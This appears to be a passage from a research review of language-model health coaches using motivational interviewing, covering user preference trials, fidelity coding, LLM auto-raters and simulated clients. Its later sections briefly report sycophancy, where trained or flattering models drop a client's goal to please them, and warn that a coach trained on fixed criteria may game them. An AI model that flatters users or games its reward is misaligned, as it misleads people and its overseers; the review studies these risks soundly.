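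After the chat, users rated the counselling style on the CEMI and completed scales for empathy, alliance and engagement. They also marked each reply as helpful, unhelpful or harmful. The chatbot had told everyone at the start that it would not give advice, but a fair number of people in the MI group still complained about the lack of it. One participant, when asked what their next step would be, answered, "You tell me." Others used such questions to work out their own solutions.

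In their full report on the trial, *LLM-based conversational agents for behaviour change support* (2025), Meyer and Elsweiler found that readiness to change rose after these short conversations. They attribute the rise to chatbot conversations in general, and credit MI with reducing potential harms. The finding is based on ratings of readiness before and after the conversations, so it doesn't show whether anyone ate differently.

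*Personalized Coaching for Lifestyle Behavior Change through Large Language Models*, by Meywirth, Janson and Söllner, provides more preliminary evidence from interviews with eight people aged 25 to 34 about coaching on activity and nutrition. The interviewees read a sample MI session in which GPT-4 had written both sides, and said what they would want from such a coach. Several wanted workout plans, recipes and reminders, and one wanted a "very strict" coach who would push them. Yet all eight valued their autonomy, and one did not want a lecture about soft drinks. Another thought the coach's summaries merely repeated what the client had said, a complaint Aimi's users also made. The interviews are useful for designing a coach, but because the interviewees did not talk to one, they can't show how people would rate it after using it.

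Meywirth also led work on an earlier prototype for activity and nutrition, with 11 participants. Karve and colleagues list its fidelity as not assessed, although another of their tables mentions an expert review for "MI alignment and safety". They also count it among the three studies with significant changes in behaviour, because users requested more resources for quitting smoking. This may be a mix-up, as the result is odd for an activity and nutrition coach.

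Human coaches find MI about diet difficult too. In *Brief Motivational Workplace Intervention to Reduce Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Consumption*, two coders used the MITI to grade 41 sessions with health care workers, without knowing the coaches' other results. The coaches reached "fair" for their technical score (3.2) and complex reflections (42%), but fell short of it for their relational score (3.1) and reflections per question (0.79). They gave information more often than they did anything else, about seven times per session. A language model would not have to be very good at MI to match them, but researchers would need to code its diet sessions in the same way to find out whether it does.

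### The 96.6% figure

Shenoi and colleagues compare their coach's 100% MI-consistency with 96.6% for a GPT-4o-based coach from *CAMI* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the group behind MIThinker. The GPT-4o coach does not specialise in diet or sleep, and no real client talked to it in the published tests.

CAMI estimates how ready the client is to change, searches a tree of topics for something that might motivate them, and then picks an MI technique. The team tested it on GPT-4o simulations of clients with problems such as drinking or smoking, using 38 profiles based on good sessions in the AnnoMI collection. A classifier proposed five possible codes for each of the coach's utterances and GPT-4o chose one, with 72.8% accuracy. The percentage follows the MISC formula, which excludes neutral responses.

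| | Reflections per question | Complex reflections | MI-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good human sessions | 1.28 | 51% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o, plain MI prompt | 0.18 | 38% | 85.0% |
| CAMI on GPT-4o | 0.56 | 57% | 96.6% |
| CAMI on Llama 3.1 70B | 1.11 | 61% | 90.7% |

Even GPT-4o with a plain prompt beat the good human counsellors on this measure, although it asked more than five questions for every reflection. CAMI scored higher for consistency when it ran on GPT-4o than on Llama, but it made only half as many reflections per question. The 96.6% is therefore as weak a sign of skill as MIBot's 98%.

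The team also reports that CAMI motivated 53% of its simulated clients, against 32% for GPT-4o with the plain prompt. But each simulated client was programmed to become more open to change only when the counsellor mentioned the motive in its profile, which is not how real people behave. CAMI searched for that motive using a tree of 59 specific topics, and the team had drawn part of the tree from AnnoMI, which was also the source of the profiles.

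Three of the paper's co-authors, two with strong counselling credentials, rated sessions for five of the client profiles. Based on their average ratings, CAMI had a MITI technical score of 3.5 and a relational score of 3.95, both in the "fair" range. The good human sessions scored about 4.0 and 4.3. The raters criticised CAMI for asking too many questions and for repeatedly reflecting on the positive side of the client's problem behaviour.

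## Do users prefer the coaching style that experts call faithful?

Most people who rated an MI chatbot had tried only one, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they would have preferred a different style. Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a more useful test at Google, reported in *Substance over Style*. They built five health coaches on the same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and had 31 people talk to all five in random order, for a total of 155 conversations.

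### Five coaches on one model

The team first interviewed 11 human coaches who worked on sleep, fitness and life in general. They used the interviews to list what a good coach does, and divided the list into substance and style. Substance covers finding out the client's goal and circumstances, making relevant recommendations and adjusting them after feedback. Style covers active listening and helping clients find their own solutions.

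The coaches differed mainly in how they moved through a conversation:

- The directive coach had a short prompt telling Gemini to be a helpful, concise health assistant. Gemini tends to offer solutions anyway, so the team added nothing else.
- The interrogative coaches checked after every message whether the user had been vague, unsure or contradictory, and if so asked a follow-up question. They were supposed to recommend something only once they knew why the user wanted the goal, what it meant to them, what limits they faced and what kinds of action they preferred.
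- The facilitative coaches used the same test for when to recommend, but had no extra check that prompted more questions. They checked instead whether the conversation had reached a good conclusion, and then summed up and encouraged the user to try the plan.

The interrogative and facilitative coaches each had a "base" and an "expert" version. The base prompt describes a well-meaning coach without formal training, who asks about the user's background before advising. The expert prompt adds instructions for Gemini to find out why the user wants to reach the goal, make them feel heard, paraphrase occasionally, and guide them without acting as an authority.

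The expert-facilitative coach sounded the most like MI, but it still gave plenty of advice. In a sample conversation about social media, it asked questions and reflected for four messages, then wrote a long paragraph telling the user to note down their purpose before opening an app and to schedule time for hobbies. A MITI coder might well accept this as advice with permission, because the user had first asked how to set healthier boundaries. Most participants chose the opening line of each chat from a list, and 17 of the 31 chose one that asked for advice.

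### What the users preferred

Each participant ranked the five coaches overall and on separate criteria. The table shows how often each coach came first or second:

| Coach | Overall | Substance (average) | Style (average) | Empathy and listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-facilitative | 61% | 66% | 44% | 61% |
| Base-facilitative | 58% | 52% | 57% | 61% |
| Directive | 42% | 44% | 45% | 35% |
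| Base-interrogative | 35% | 32% | 39% | 26% |
| Expert-interrogative | 3% | 7% | 14% | 16% |

The paper's breakdown by criterion and its later discussion both put the expert version of the interrogative coach last, although one passage swaps the overall figures for the two interrogative coaches. Only one person in 31 placed the expert version in their top two, while 68% ranked one of the facilitative coaches first.

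The directive coach came third, which is evidence that users didn't simply want advice as soon as possible. Everyone who ranked it first had moderate or extensive experience with chatbots, and Srinivas and colleagues suggest that these users preferred what they were used to. The percentages imply that 7 of the 24 experienced users ranked it first and none of the 7 less experienced users did. A split like that would happen about 13% of the time if experience made no difference, so the evidence for a link with experience is weak.

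The same expert prompt produced both the most popular coach and the least popular one. Both versions had instructions to explore users' reasons and make them feel heard, yet 61% of users put the facilitative version in their top two for empathy and only 16% did so for the interrogative version. Users evidently objected to the coach's repeated questions rather than to being asked why at all. One participant said the questions made the conversation feel "one sided".

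The interrogative coaches also could not detect when a conversation was over. In a sample chat, the user said "That's a good suggestion, thanks," and the expert-interrogative coach responded with another instruction about where to leave the phone. Users had to break off 58% of conversations with the base-interrogative coach and 71% with the expert-interrogative one, compared with 16% to 26% for the other three. Users may therefore have disliked the interrogative coaches partly because they failed to end conversations.

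The participants were also a fairly narrow group. All but one were under 45, most were men, and the team recruited them by email and word of mouth. Each discussed the same problem five times in an hour and a half, which must have made a long series of questions more tiresome by the end.

### Did exploring motives make users less satisfied?

After each conversation, users rated their overall satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said how far they agreed with 19 statements. Six concerned usability, four the working alliance, four came from the CEMI, and five were about setting a specific, measurable goal. Srinivas and colleagues dropped statements that overlapped too much with others and fitted a regression to the remaining 13:

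satisfaction = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₃x₁₃ + u

Each x is a user's answer to one statement, and u accounts for some people giving higher ratings than others. Each b is the expected change in satisfaction when the corresponding answer rises by one point and the other twelve stay the same.

| The coach … | b | p |
|---|---|---|
| was realistic and engaging | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| handled my feedback well | 0.21 | 0.004 |
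| helped me feel confident about changing (CEMI) | 0.16 | 0.018 |
| helped me understand and frame my goals | 0.15 | 0.032 |
| helped me talk about changing (CEMI) | 0.09 | 0.126 |
| failed to recognise many of my inputs | −0.11 | 0.018 |
| helped me explore the motivation behind my goal (CEMI) | −0.15 | 0.003 |

Srinivas and colleagues think the expert-interrogative coach explains the last row, which otherwise looks bad for MI because exploring a person's own reasons is central to the method. This coach often asked about motives, and users disliked it for other reasons, so motives and dissatisfaction appeared in the same conversations. Some participants praised its questions. One said it asked a more searching "why" than any of the others, and another liked that it focused on the cause of their stress (work) rather than the symptom (waking at night).

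This explanation is plausible, and the team could have checked it by adding the identity of the coach to the regression. The −0.15 also calls for caution because it compares people who felt equally confident, equally clear about their goals and equally well understood. If exploring motives made someone's goals clearer, that benefit is counted in the coefficient for the statement about goals, and the coefficient for the statement about motives reflects only what remains. So the result doesn't show that people would be more pleased with a coach that didn't explore their motives.

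The CEMI items were not all related to satisfaction in the same direction. Confidence about changing, which MI also tries to build, was associated with higher satisfaction by about the same amount.

### How far the experts agreed with the users

Three of the coaches from the original interviews read all 155 transcripts and answered the same 19 questions. The team averaged their answers and compared them with the users' own, using the intraclass correlation:

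| Questions about | Agreement between experts and users |
|---|---|
| Usability | 0.52 |
| Working alliance | 0.48 |
| Goal-setting | 0.48 |
| MI (CEMI items) | 0.25 |

Srinivas and colleagues count agreement above 0.4 as fair, so the experts agreed reasonably well except on MI. Among the MI items, they agreed least on whether the coach had helped the user explore their motivation (0.12).

The experts filled in a client questionnaire on the client's behalf, so the 0.25 doesn't show whether users and experts disagree about faithful MI. A statement like "the agent helped me feel confident in my ability to change" is about the user's feelings, which a reader of the transcript can only guess at. The experts did not code anything with the MITI, in which a coder judges what the coach did, and the paper describes them as experienced health coaches, not as trained MI coders.

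The correlation also doesn't show which way the two groups differed or how much of the difference is noise. The paper doesn't report how well the experts agreed with each other. If three coaches reading the same transcript gave quite different answers about motivation, there would be little reason to expect their average to match the user's answer.

### Experiments that changed the style on purpose

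Controlled experiments that compare an MI chatbot with one using another approach give better evidence of what users prefer. The clearest preference for MI comes from a trial of scripted chatbots. He, Basar and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, randomly assigned 229 smokers to an MI chatbot or a confrontational one. In both, software interpreted what people typed and picked the best-fitting reply from a set the researchers wrote in advance, rather than generating one with a language model.

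Confrontational counselling comes from alcohol treatment and aims to break through a client's denial. If a smoker said that smoking only at parties wasn't so bad, the confrontational chatbot challenged this with facts the smoker hadn't asked for. It also gave direct advice on how to quit. The MI chatbot asked open questions, reflected the answers and asked permission before giving information. It told a smoker worried about stained teeth that they cared about how they looked and smelled and could see smoking getting in the way.

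| After two short sessions | MI | Confrontational |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.41 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.59 | 2.94 |
| Alliance (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.22 |
| Engagement (1–5) | 3.40 | 3.14 |
| Intention to quit (0–10) | 6.26 | 5.91 |
| Confidence in resisting cigarettes (1–5) | 2.74 | 2.82 |

Users clearly liked the MI chatbot better. The two groups hardly differed in intention to quit or confidence, although in an exploratory analysis, intention rose more between the two sessions in the MI group. The participants were light smokers, aged 21 on average, who took part for course credit, so heavier smokers might have reacted differently. Slightly more people dropped out of the MI group (23% against 18%), and if those who left were the ones who disliked the chatbot, its ratings are a little too high.

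In this trial, He et al. gave users a questionnaire based on the CEMI, and users rated the MI chatbot as more MI-like (3.77 against 3.21). This confirms that users noticed the difference in style, but nobody coded fidelity, so an expert might still have found the MI clumsy.

Confrontation is also a weak comparison because it is close to the opposite of MI. *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2022) compared an MI chatbot with a neutral one in an earlier trial with 153 smokers and found no significant difference. Together, the two trials suggest that people dislike being argued with more than they like MI in particular. In interviews after the second trial, people in both groups wanted more facts and more detail about ways to quit.

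Chauvin, Clavel and colleagues (2023) tested a subtler contrast in *A virtual coach with more or less empathy*. Their animated coach, Jean, looked like a fit man of about 60, and the participants were French adults over 50 who wanted to be more active. Jean didn't use a language model either. He followed a tree of 81 statements, and users replied mostly by clicking buttons. In the non-directive version, users could voice doubts, and Jean asked permission before moving on. In the directed version, the team reworded the negative answers as positive ones, removed the options to exit and made everyone choose an activity. A third group read a website with the same content.

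The results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the non-directive coach "tends to be perceived" as more empathetic and trustworthy. Empathy averaged 3.88 for the non-directive coach and 3.70 for the directed one, on items scored from 1 to 5, and satisfaction was slightly lower for the non-directive coach (3.90 against 4.06). None of the differences was significant, and with 16 people in each group, only a very large one would have been. Chauvin and colleagues suspect that the two versions were too similar. They also cite an earlier experiment in which users felt more confident after talking to an agent that steered them into change talk than after talking to one that didn't.

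### The same comparison with language models

Evidence from language models is harder to find. In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025) had about two dozen people talk about their diet with two versions of Llama 3 8B, in varying order. One version had an ordinary prompt, while the other, CounselLLM, had sample exchanges to imitate and a prompt based on MI and a theory of the stages people go through as they change. The team recruited only people who meant to eat better within six months but not within the next 30 days, the ambivalent people MI is meant for. Few of the other studies selected for them.

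Participants' intention to change their diet immediately rose after both chatbots but considerably more after CounselLLM (p < 0.001). In interviews, they called CounselLLM warm and responsive but said the ordinary version wrote dense, technical paragraphs and asked too few follow-up questions. The researchers collected formal acceptance ratings only for CounselLLM, so the two chatbots can't be compared on that measure. They counted MI techniques but did not grade fidelity with the MITI.

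CounselLLM corrected misconceptions, recommended foods from official guidelines and broke goals into small steps. It also asked one participant how their sugar addiction fitted with the kind of person they wanted to be, a question the participant found uncomfortable but useful. So the version that people preferred listened first and then advised, much like Google's facilitative coaches.

Users don't always prefer a warmer coach either. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people three versions of a GPT-4o activity coach over six weeks. Participants often rated the version instructed not to be empathetic as more engaging and useful.

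### The studies side by side

Jha and colleagues argue that users' acceptability ratings are not necessarily linked to fidelity or to clinical improvement. To test the first part of that claim, a study needs an independent fidelity score and user ratings for the same conversations, preferably for more than one coach. Hardly any have both:

| Study | User rating | Fidelity measure | Did they agree? |
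|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues (Gemini) | 68% ranked a facilitative coach first | None; coaches answered client questions | Weakly on MI items (0.25), but not a test of fidelity |
| Jörke and colleagues (GPT-4) | 4.8 of 5 for support, 4.5 for empathy | MITI counts, three coders per chat | No: 0.13 reflections per question |
| Shenoi and colleagues (Llama 3.3) | No significant difference between three coaches | MISC, one expert | Partly: same order on empathy |
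| Ali and colleagues (GPT-4o) | CARE 42 of 50 | GPT-4o coding: 98% MI-consistent | Both high, but only one coach |
| He and colleagues, 2024 (scripted) | MI higher: 3.85 v 3.41 | None; users' CEMI answers | Untested |
| He and colleagues, 2022 (scripted) | No significant difference from neutral | None by experts | Untested |
| Chauvin and colleagues (scripted) | No significant difference: 3.90 v 4.06 | None | Untested |
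| Bak and colleagues (Llama 3) | High for MI version; other not rated | Counts of MI techniques | Untested |
| Li and colleagues, six-week study (GPT-4o) | Often higher without empathy | None; empathy set by prompt | Untested |

Only GPTCoach and Aimi, in the second and third rows, had human experts code the conversations that users rated. The two studies had 34 users in total, and neither compared a highly faithful coach with an unfaithful one. The mismatch between experts and users is therefore partly an impression, drawn from complaints about too many questions, too much repetition and too little advice. But those complaints recur across quite different systems, so they need explaining.

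### Three explanations for the mismatch

Users may want more advice than MI allows, but if so, they seem to want it after the coach has done some listening. Some of MIBot's users wanted more direct advice, and GPTCoach's users rated it highly despite its unsolicited persuasion. However, users preferred two coaches that asked questions first to Google's directive coach, and smokers liked the confrontational chatbot less even though it gave more information unprompted.

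Another explanation is that the models practise MI badly. At least once, Aimi answered a request for suggestions with another question, which is not especially faithful to MI because the client had given permission by asking. The two expert coaches at Google fit this explanation well, because the same instructions about motives and listening gave good results in one conversation flow and very poor results in the other. An MI trainer would probably have marked down the question-heavy version too. But users who simply want instructions would still be unhappy with skilled MI.

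The scoring may also be at fault if it rewards how often a coach uses a technique. A reflection in every message raises the ratio of reflections to questions whether or not it helps the client. Steenstra and colleagues' alcohol counsellor earned good scores for the same complex reflections that MI professionals disliked. But this can't explain much of the results for GPTCoach or Aimi, which both made fewer reflections than questions, or for Google's coaches, which nobody coded. The MITI's global ratings are also meant to identify coaches that use techniques mechanically, but most chatbot studies with user ratings didn't collect them.

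Poorly practiced motivational interviewing seems to best explain most of the complaints so far. It explains why users like coaches that listen and then advise, and why they are irritated by ones that repeat or interrogate. The evidence is limited, and a good experiment could overturn this explanation.

Such an experiment could use one model and randomly assign ambivalent people to coaches that differ only in when they give advice: never, only on request, or whenever the model has a suggestion. MITI coders would grade the transcripts without knowing which coach produced them. If users preferred the coach that volunteered suggestions to the one that advised only on request, they would want something that MI itself limits. If they were equally happy with both and disliked only the coach that never advised, the problem would be how developers have implemented MI.

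The researchers could also test the scoring by varying how often the coach reflects. If users and the coders' global ratings both favoured the coach that reflected less, but the counts favoured the other, then that other coach would be scoring higher on the counts for the quantity of its reflections. Including a skilled MI counsellor who types quickly would also help, since the human in Aimi's study was a slow novice. If users found the skilled counsellor annoying too, better models would not solve the problem.

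### What a coach trained on satisfaction might stop doing

The explanation matters because developers commonly train models on people's preferences. Someone compares two possible replies, and the training makes the model more likely to write replies like the preferred one. No health coach described here learned from its own users' satisfaction in this way, but researchers have begun to evaluate coaches on satisfaction ratings. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) analysed 280 ratings of individual replies from seven users. Replies averaged 4.02 out of 5 when the coach had used a software tool and 4.38 when it had not. Training on those ratings alone might produce a coach that uses its tools less, even if the tools improve its answers.

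If users really want the advice that MI limits, a coach trained on user satisfaction would learn to advise without asking permission, skip questions about motives, and move to planning early. People who had already decided to change might lose little, but ambivalent people would lose the part of the conversation designed for them.

If the models have been practising MI badly, the same training might raise both fidelity and satisfaction by removing the parroting, the stacked questions and the refusals to make a suggestion. But a low rating doesn't show what the user disliked. A user who dislikes a clumsy question about motives gives the same 2 out of 5 as one who dislikes all such questions, so the model might stop asking about motives when it only needed to ask better questions.

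If fidelity scores rise with the number of reflections and affirmations, a coach trained on user satisfaction would score lower because it would reflect and affirm less often. A developer monitoring fidelity might then conclude that the coach had got worse, even though users had lost nothing.

There is one more thing a coach might stop doing under any of these explanations, which is keeping the client's goal in view when the client argues against it. In a study from July 2026, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, trained three small open models on points in the AnnoMI demonstration sessions where clients had voiced sustain talk. The training penalised confrontational replies, such as arguing, warning or lecturing. An AI judge then compared each trained model's replies with the original's in 142 new situations:

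| Model | Trained reply better at keeping the goal alive | Trained reply better at respecting the client |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 55% |

A score of 50% would mean no change. All three models became worse at keeping the conversation on the client's goal, and only two became more respectful. In one example, a client said they drank only five or six beers, spread over the evening. The original model replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about that. The trained model said "That's a good point" and agreed that the total mattered less than the way the client drank. The original reply is a bit preachy, but the trained one drops the subject. A good MI counsellor would have avoided both problems, perhaps by reflecting that the client paces their drinking and asking what made them keep count.

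Chen and colleagues got a larger gain in respect (81%) by telling Qwen3 in its prompt how to handle resistance, with no significant loss of persistence. They conclude that the training, not the gentler manner, caused the trained model's loss. That is plausible, but the prompted model scored 45% on persistence, and the margins of error for 45% and 40% overlap. Persistence was also hard to judge, as the three human coders who checked the replies agreed poorly on it.

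The preferences in this study came from an AI judge, not from users, but users might well push a model in the same direction. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment outside coaching in which 500 people talked to a flattering assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, and 55% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

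Developers can train on fidelity instead. The rubric in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a coach the lowest mark for lecturing, giving unsolicited advice to someone who is upset, or asking several questions at once, and only 2 out of 5 for cheerleading. A coach trained this way should flatter users less. But it would still inherit any flaw in the rubric, and a model trained long enough on fixed criteria may learn to satisfy them without helping users.

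## Can a language model replace the expert coder?

Training a coach on fidelity or grading thousands of chats requires scores faster than trained coders can produce them, so researchers have turned to language models as auto-raters. These models seem able to sort single utterances into broad classes with reasonable consistency, but they are much less reliable on complex reflections and whole conversations.

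### From transcript to score

AutoMISC, the software behind MIBot's fidelity scores, first uses GPT-4o to split each turn into utterances. It then labels each of the counsellor's utterances as MI-consistent, MI-inconsistent, a reflection, a question or something else, with up to five earlier turns as context. It uses a separate prompt to sort the client's utterances into change talk, sustain talk and neutral talk. Finally, it calculates the summary scores from these labels with simple arithmetic.

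Suppose a coach writes to a smoker, "Cutting down to five a day took real effort. What helped you do it?" AutoMISC should split this into an affirmation, which is MI-consistent, and a question. If the smoker replies, "I did it for my kids. But I can't do it now. I'm too stressed," AutoMISC should label one statement as change talk and two as sustain talk, so the smoker's share of change talk is 33%.

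How a transcript is split into utterances affects the result as much as how those utterances are labelled. In one example from AutoMISC's instructions, a client says in four short sentences that they can't quit, which counts as four utterances. A client who made the same point in one long sentence would add only one utterance of sustain talk to the total.

The five-turn limit could also cause errors. Under the MITI, permission to give advice can last several minutes. If a smoker asked for suggestions eight turns ago, the request is no longer in GPT-4o's input, and the model may label the coach's next suggestion as unsolicited.

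### Agreement on single utterances

To validate AutoMISC, Ali and colleagues had two MI clinicians and two non-experts label ten of MIBot's 106 conversations. These ten contained 580 utterances by the chatbot and 241 by smokers. Agreement among the four annotators (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.68 for the counsellor codes and 0.67 for the client codes, which most researchers would call substantial.

A group kappa mixes the software's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other, so the pairwise figures are more useful for judging the software itself. AutoMISC's kappa with the two clinicians was 0.63 and 0.58 on counsellor codes, and 0.63 and 0.69 on client codes. All pairs of raters fell between 0.55 and 0.81, which puts AutoMISC towards the lower end of the range on counsellor codes. The team also reports that the agreement was significantly better than chance, but this is a weak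 test of whether the software can replace an expert coder.

AutoMISC's task was easier than full MISC coding. Its five classes don't separate simple from complex reflections, or open from closed questions, so it can't produce the MITI's share of complex reflections. The ten conversations were also a poor test of whether it detects bad practice. AutoMISC itself classed only about 2% of MIBot's utterances as inconsistent with MI, which would be a dozen at most among the 580, so missing half of them would barely lower the kappa. AutoMISC did score demonstrations of poor counselling much lower than demonstrations of good counselling, which is somewhat reassuring.

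A separate validation paper, *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts* (Ali, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), reports an overall accuracy of 82%, not corrected for chance.

*Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention* (Cardozo, Brown and colleagues, August 2026) used finer categories to compare GPT-4.1 with two certified facilitators of a Colombian school programme. All three coded 72 Spanish-language messages from two practice sessions, in which a facilitator talked with a chatbot playing a teenager.

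| Cohen's kappa | Two facilitators | GPT-4.1 and facilitator 1 | GPT-4.1 and facilitator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Affirmations | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Open questions | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Closed questions | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Simple reflections | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Complex reflections | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-4.1 did about as well as a second facilitator on the first three rows. It failed on complex reflections, finding none, while one facilitator found four and the other three. Raw agreement on that code was still about 95%, since almost no messages contained a complex reflection.

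Those few misses would change the grade. Each facilitator counted equal numbers of simple and complex reflections, so 50% were complex, which is the MITI's threshold for "good". GPT-4.1 counted two simple reflections and no complex ones, or 0% complex. Cardozo and colleagues note that older text classifiers were also weaker on reflections than on questions.

The three coders also completed a 21-item checklist for each session, recording whether the facilitator had covered the programme's steps. The abstract highlights that GPT-4.1 agreed better with one facilitator (0.67) than the two facilitators agreed with each other (0.53), but omits its agreement with the other facilitator (0.26). With only two sessions, the confidence intervals are too wide for any of these differences to mean much. Cardozo and colleagues sensibly recommend that a model do the first pass and people review the harder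 codes.

### A machine that was harsher than people

GPTCoach offers a rare chance to see how much a study's result depends on the coder. After a human coder had graded the 320 replies in the blind comparison with plain GPT-4, its developers had GPT-4 code them too:

| | Plain GPT-4 | GPTCoach |
|---|---|---|
| MI-inconsistent codes, human coder | 17.1% | 3.5% |
| MI-inconsistent codes, GPT-4 as coder | 22.9% | 14.5% |
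| Replies with unsolicited persuasion, human coder | 43.1% | 8.1% |
| Replies with unsolicited advice, GPT-4 as coder | 100% | 52.5% |

GPTCoach did better than plain GPT-4 with either coder, but the gap in inconsistent codes shrank from 13.6 percentage points with the human coder to 8.4 with GPT-4 as the coder. The share of inconsistent codes in plain GPT-4's replies was nearly five times GPTCoach's according to the human coder, but only 1.6 times according to GPT-4.

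Part of the difference comes from the coding scheme, because the human used the MITI and GPT-4 used codes from the MISC. The prompt probably contributed too, because it asked GPT-4 for "all possible strategies" in each sentence. In the full conversations with users, GPT-4 assigned an average of 4.5 codes per message, while the human experts assigned 2.3. The developers call the two sets of results highly analogous, which is fair for the ranking but not for the amount of unsolicited advice.

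GPT-4 coded these replies more strictly than the human coder did, even though it had written all of them. An auto-rater can therefore be too strict or too lenient, and a developer needs some human coding to find out which.

### Judging a whole conversation

Google's study of five coaches gave an auto-rater a different task. Srinivas and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash read each of the 155 transcripts and answer the same 19 questions as the users and the three health coaches who served as experts. Agreement is again the intraclass correlation:

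| Questions about | Gemini and experts | Gemini and users |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Working alliance | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Goal-setting | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| MI (CEMI items) | −0.09 | 0.26 |

A correlation of −0.09 means no agreement. The estimate can fall slightly below zero when two raters' scores for the same transcript differ at least as much as their scores for different transcripts. Gemini's answers about MI therefore could not be used to predict the experts' answers. But Gemini's agreement with the users' own answers to these questions was about as weak as the experts' (0.26 against 0.25).

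Labelling utterances might be easier for a model than scoring whole sessions, because the evidence for a label is mostly in the sentence itself and the few before it, and many codes have obvious markers, such as a question mark or the word "should". *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (2021), which describes an earlier automated coder, notes that a coder picks a category for an utterance, while session-level codes can require a numerical value. To choose that value, a rater has to weigh the whole conversation, including what the coach failed to do. For example, if a coach never returns to a client's remark about her children, no single utterance will show the mistake.

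Random labelling errors also tend to cancel out in a session's totals, but systematic errors, such as GPT-4.1's failure to find complex reflections, remain however long the session is.

The two studies are not directly comparable, though. Srinivas and colleagues asked Gemini to fill in a client questionnaire, partly about the client's feelings, rather than give MITI ratings. Cardozo and colleagues did not test global ratings such as empathy. To settle the question, a study would need to have one model and trained coders do both tasks on the same transcripts. The model should be a current one, since GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash are all well out of date.

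### Clients who are too easy to persuade

Some researchers automate the client as well as the coder, which lets them test a coach in hundreds of conversations overnight. The results depend heavily on how the simulated client behaves. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, using three counsellors: MIBot, a version of MIBot built for evoking, and one instructed to be pushy and confrontational. The team, which includes several of MIBot's developers, ran everything on GPT-5.2.

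The ordinary simulated clients each had a profile of a smoker's background, motives, barriers and possible next steps, and could mention any of it from the start. The team's new clients, called Evoke-Sim, begin with only the background. Software releases at most one more item per turn, and only if the counsellor has asked for that kind. A client must express both sides of its ambivalence, then more change talk than sustain talk, before it discusses next steps. If the counsellor asks for a commitment too often before then, the client ends the conversation.

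| Conversations that ended in a commitment | Ordinary simulated client | Evoke-Sim |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontational counsellor | 89% | 0% |
| MIBot | 94% | 23% |
| MIBot built for evoking | 100% | 99% |

If 89% of ordinary simulated clients give in to a confrontational counsellor, they are clearly useless for telling good MI from bad. They also distorted the fidelity scores. GPT-5.2 gave the confrontational counsellor 3.9 out of 5 for cultivating change talk with the ordinary clients, but 1.1 with Evoke-Sim. The MITI rates the counsellor's effort, but here the rating seems to have followed how readily the client agreed. The automated coding also classed about two-thirds of the confrontational counsellor's reflections as complex, well above the threshold for "good", so either the coding was wrong or the share of complex reflections is a poor measure of skill.

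Evoke-Sim separates the counsellors much better, but partly because it was built on the assumption that MI works. When the counsellor breaks MI principles, the software makes the simulated client refuse or argue for staying the same, so the confrontational counsellor could hardly have succeeded. The 99% is also inflated, because the counsellor built for evoking received the simulator's own signals about the client's state, which no human counsellor gets. Evoke-Sim therefore tests whether a counsellor follows the theory, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure patient outcomes.

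Simulated clients also make things up. An automated check found facts that weren't in the visible profile in 55% of the ordinary simulated clients' turns and 47% of Evoke-Sim's, compared with 7% of real smokers' turns. The smokers' figure is low partly because the team extracted the profiles from their own conversations. The ordinary simulated clients also revealed their motives and barriers much faster than real smokers did, sometimes revealing a fifth of them within the first few turns.

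### Training a coach against a simulated client

*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, from a University of Utah team in May 2026, uses both kinds of automation to train a coach. The coach and the client are two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. The coach learns to give replies that score well on MI, while the client learns to say things that lower the coach's score.

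In each of 13 rounds, the two models begin a conversation, then branch it. The coach writes three replies, the client writes three responses to each, and so on for four steps, which gives 81 continuations. A third model, GPT-5.4-mini, scores every coach reply from 1 to 5 on cultivating change talk, softening sustain talk and empathy to provide the training signal. Before scoring, it identifies the client's state (emotional or ambivalent, for example) and labels each sentence of the reply as one of 17 types, such as "affirmation" or "unsolicited advice".

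A good question may earn only a moderate score itself but lead to a better conversation. The method therefore adds later scores to each reply's value:

Q = score of this reply + γ × average Q of what follows

Here γ is a discount that gives later turns less weight. Client messages aren't scored, so their value comes entirely from the turns that follow. The team calculates Q separately for each of the three dimensions. One reply counts as better than another only if its Q is at least as high on all three and higher on at least one, so a reply that scores higher on empathy but lower on change talk doesn't count as better.

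The pairs of better and worse replies then go into direct preference optimisation, a standard training method that minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(better) / π_ref(better)) − log(π(worse) / π_ref(worse))])

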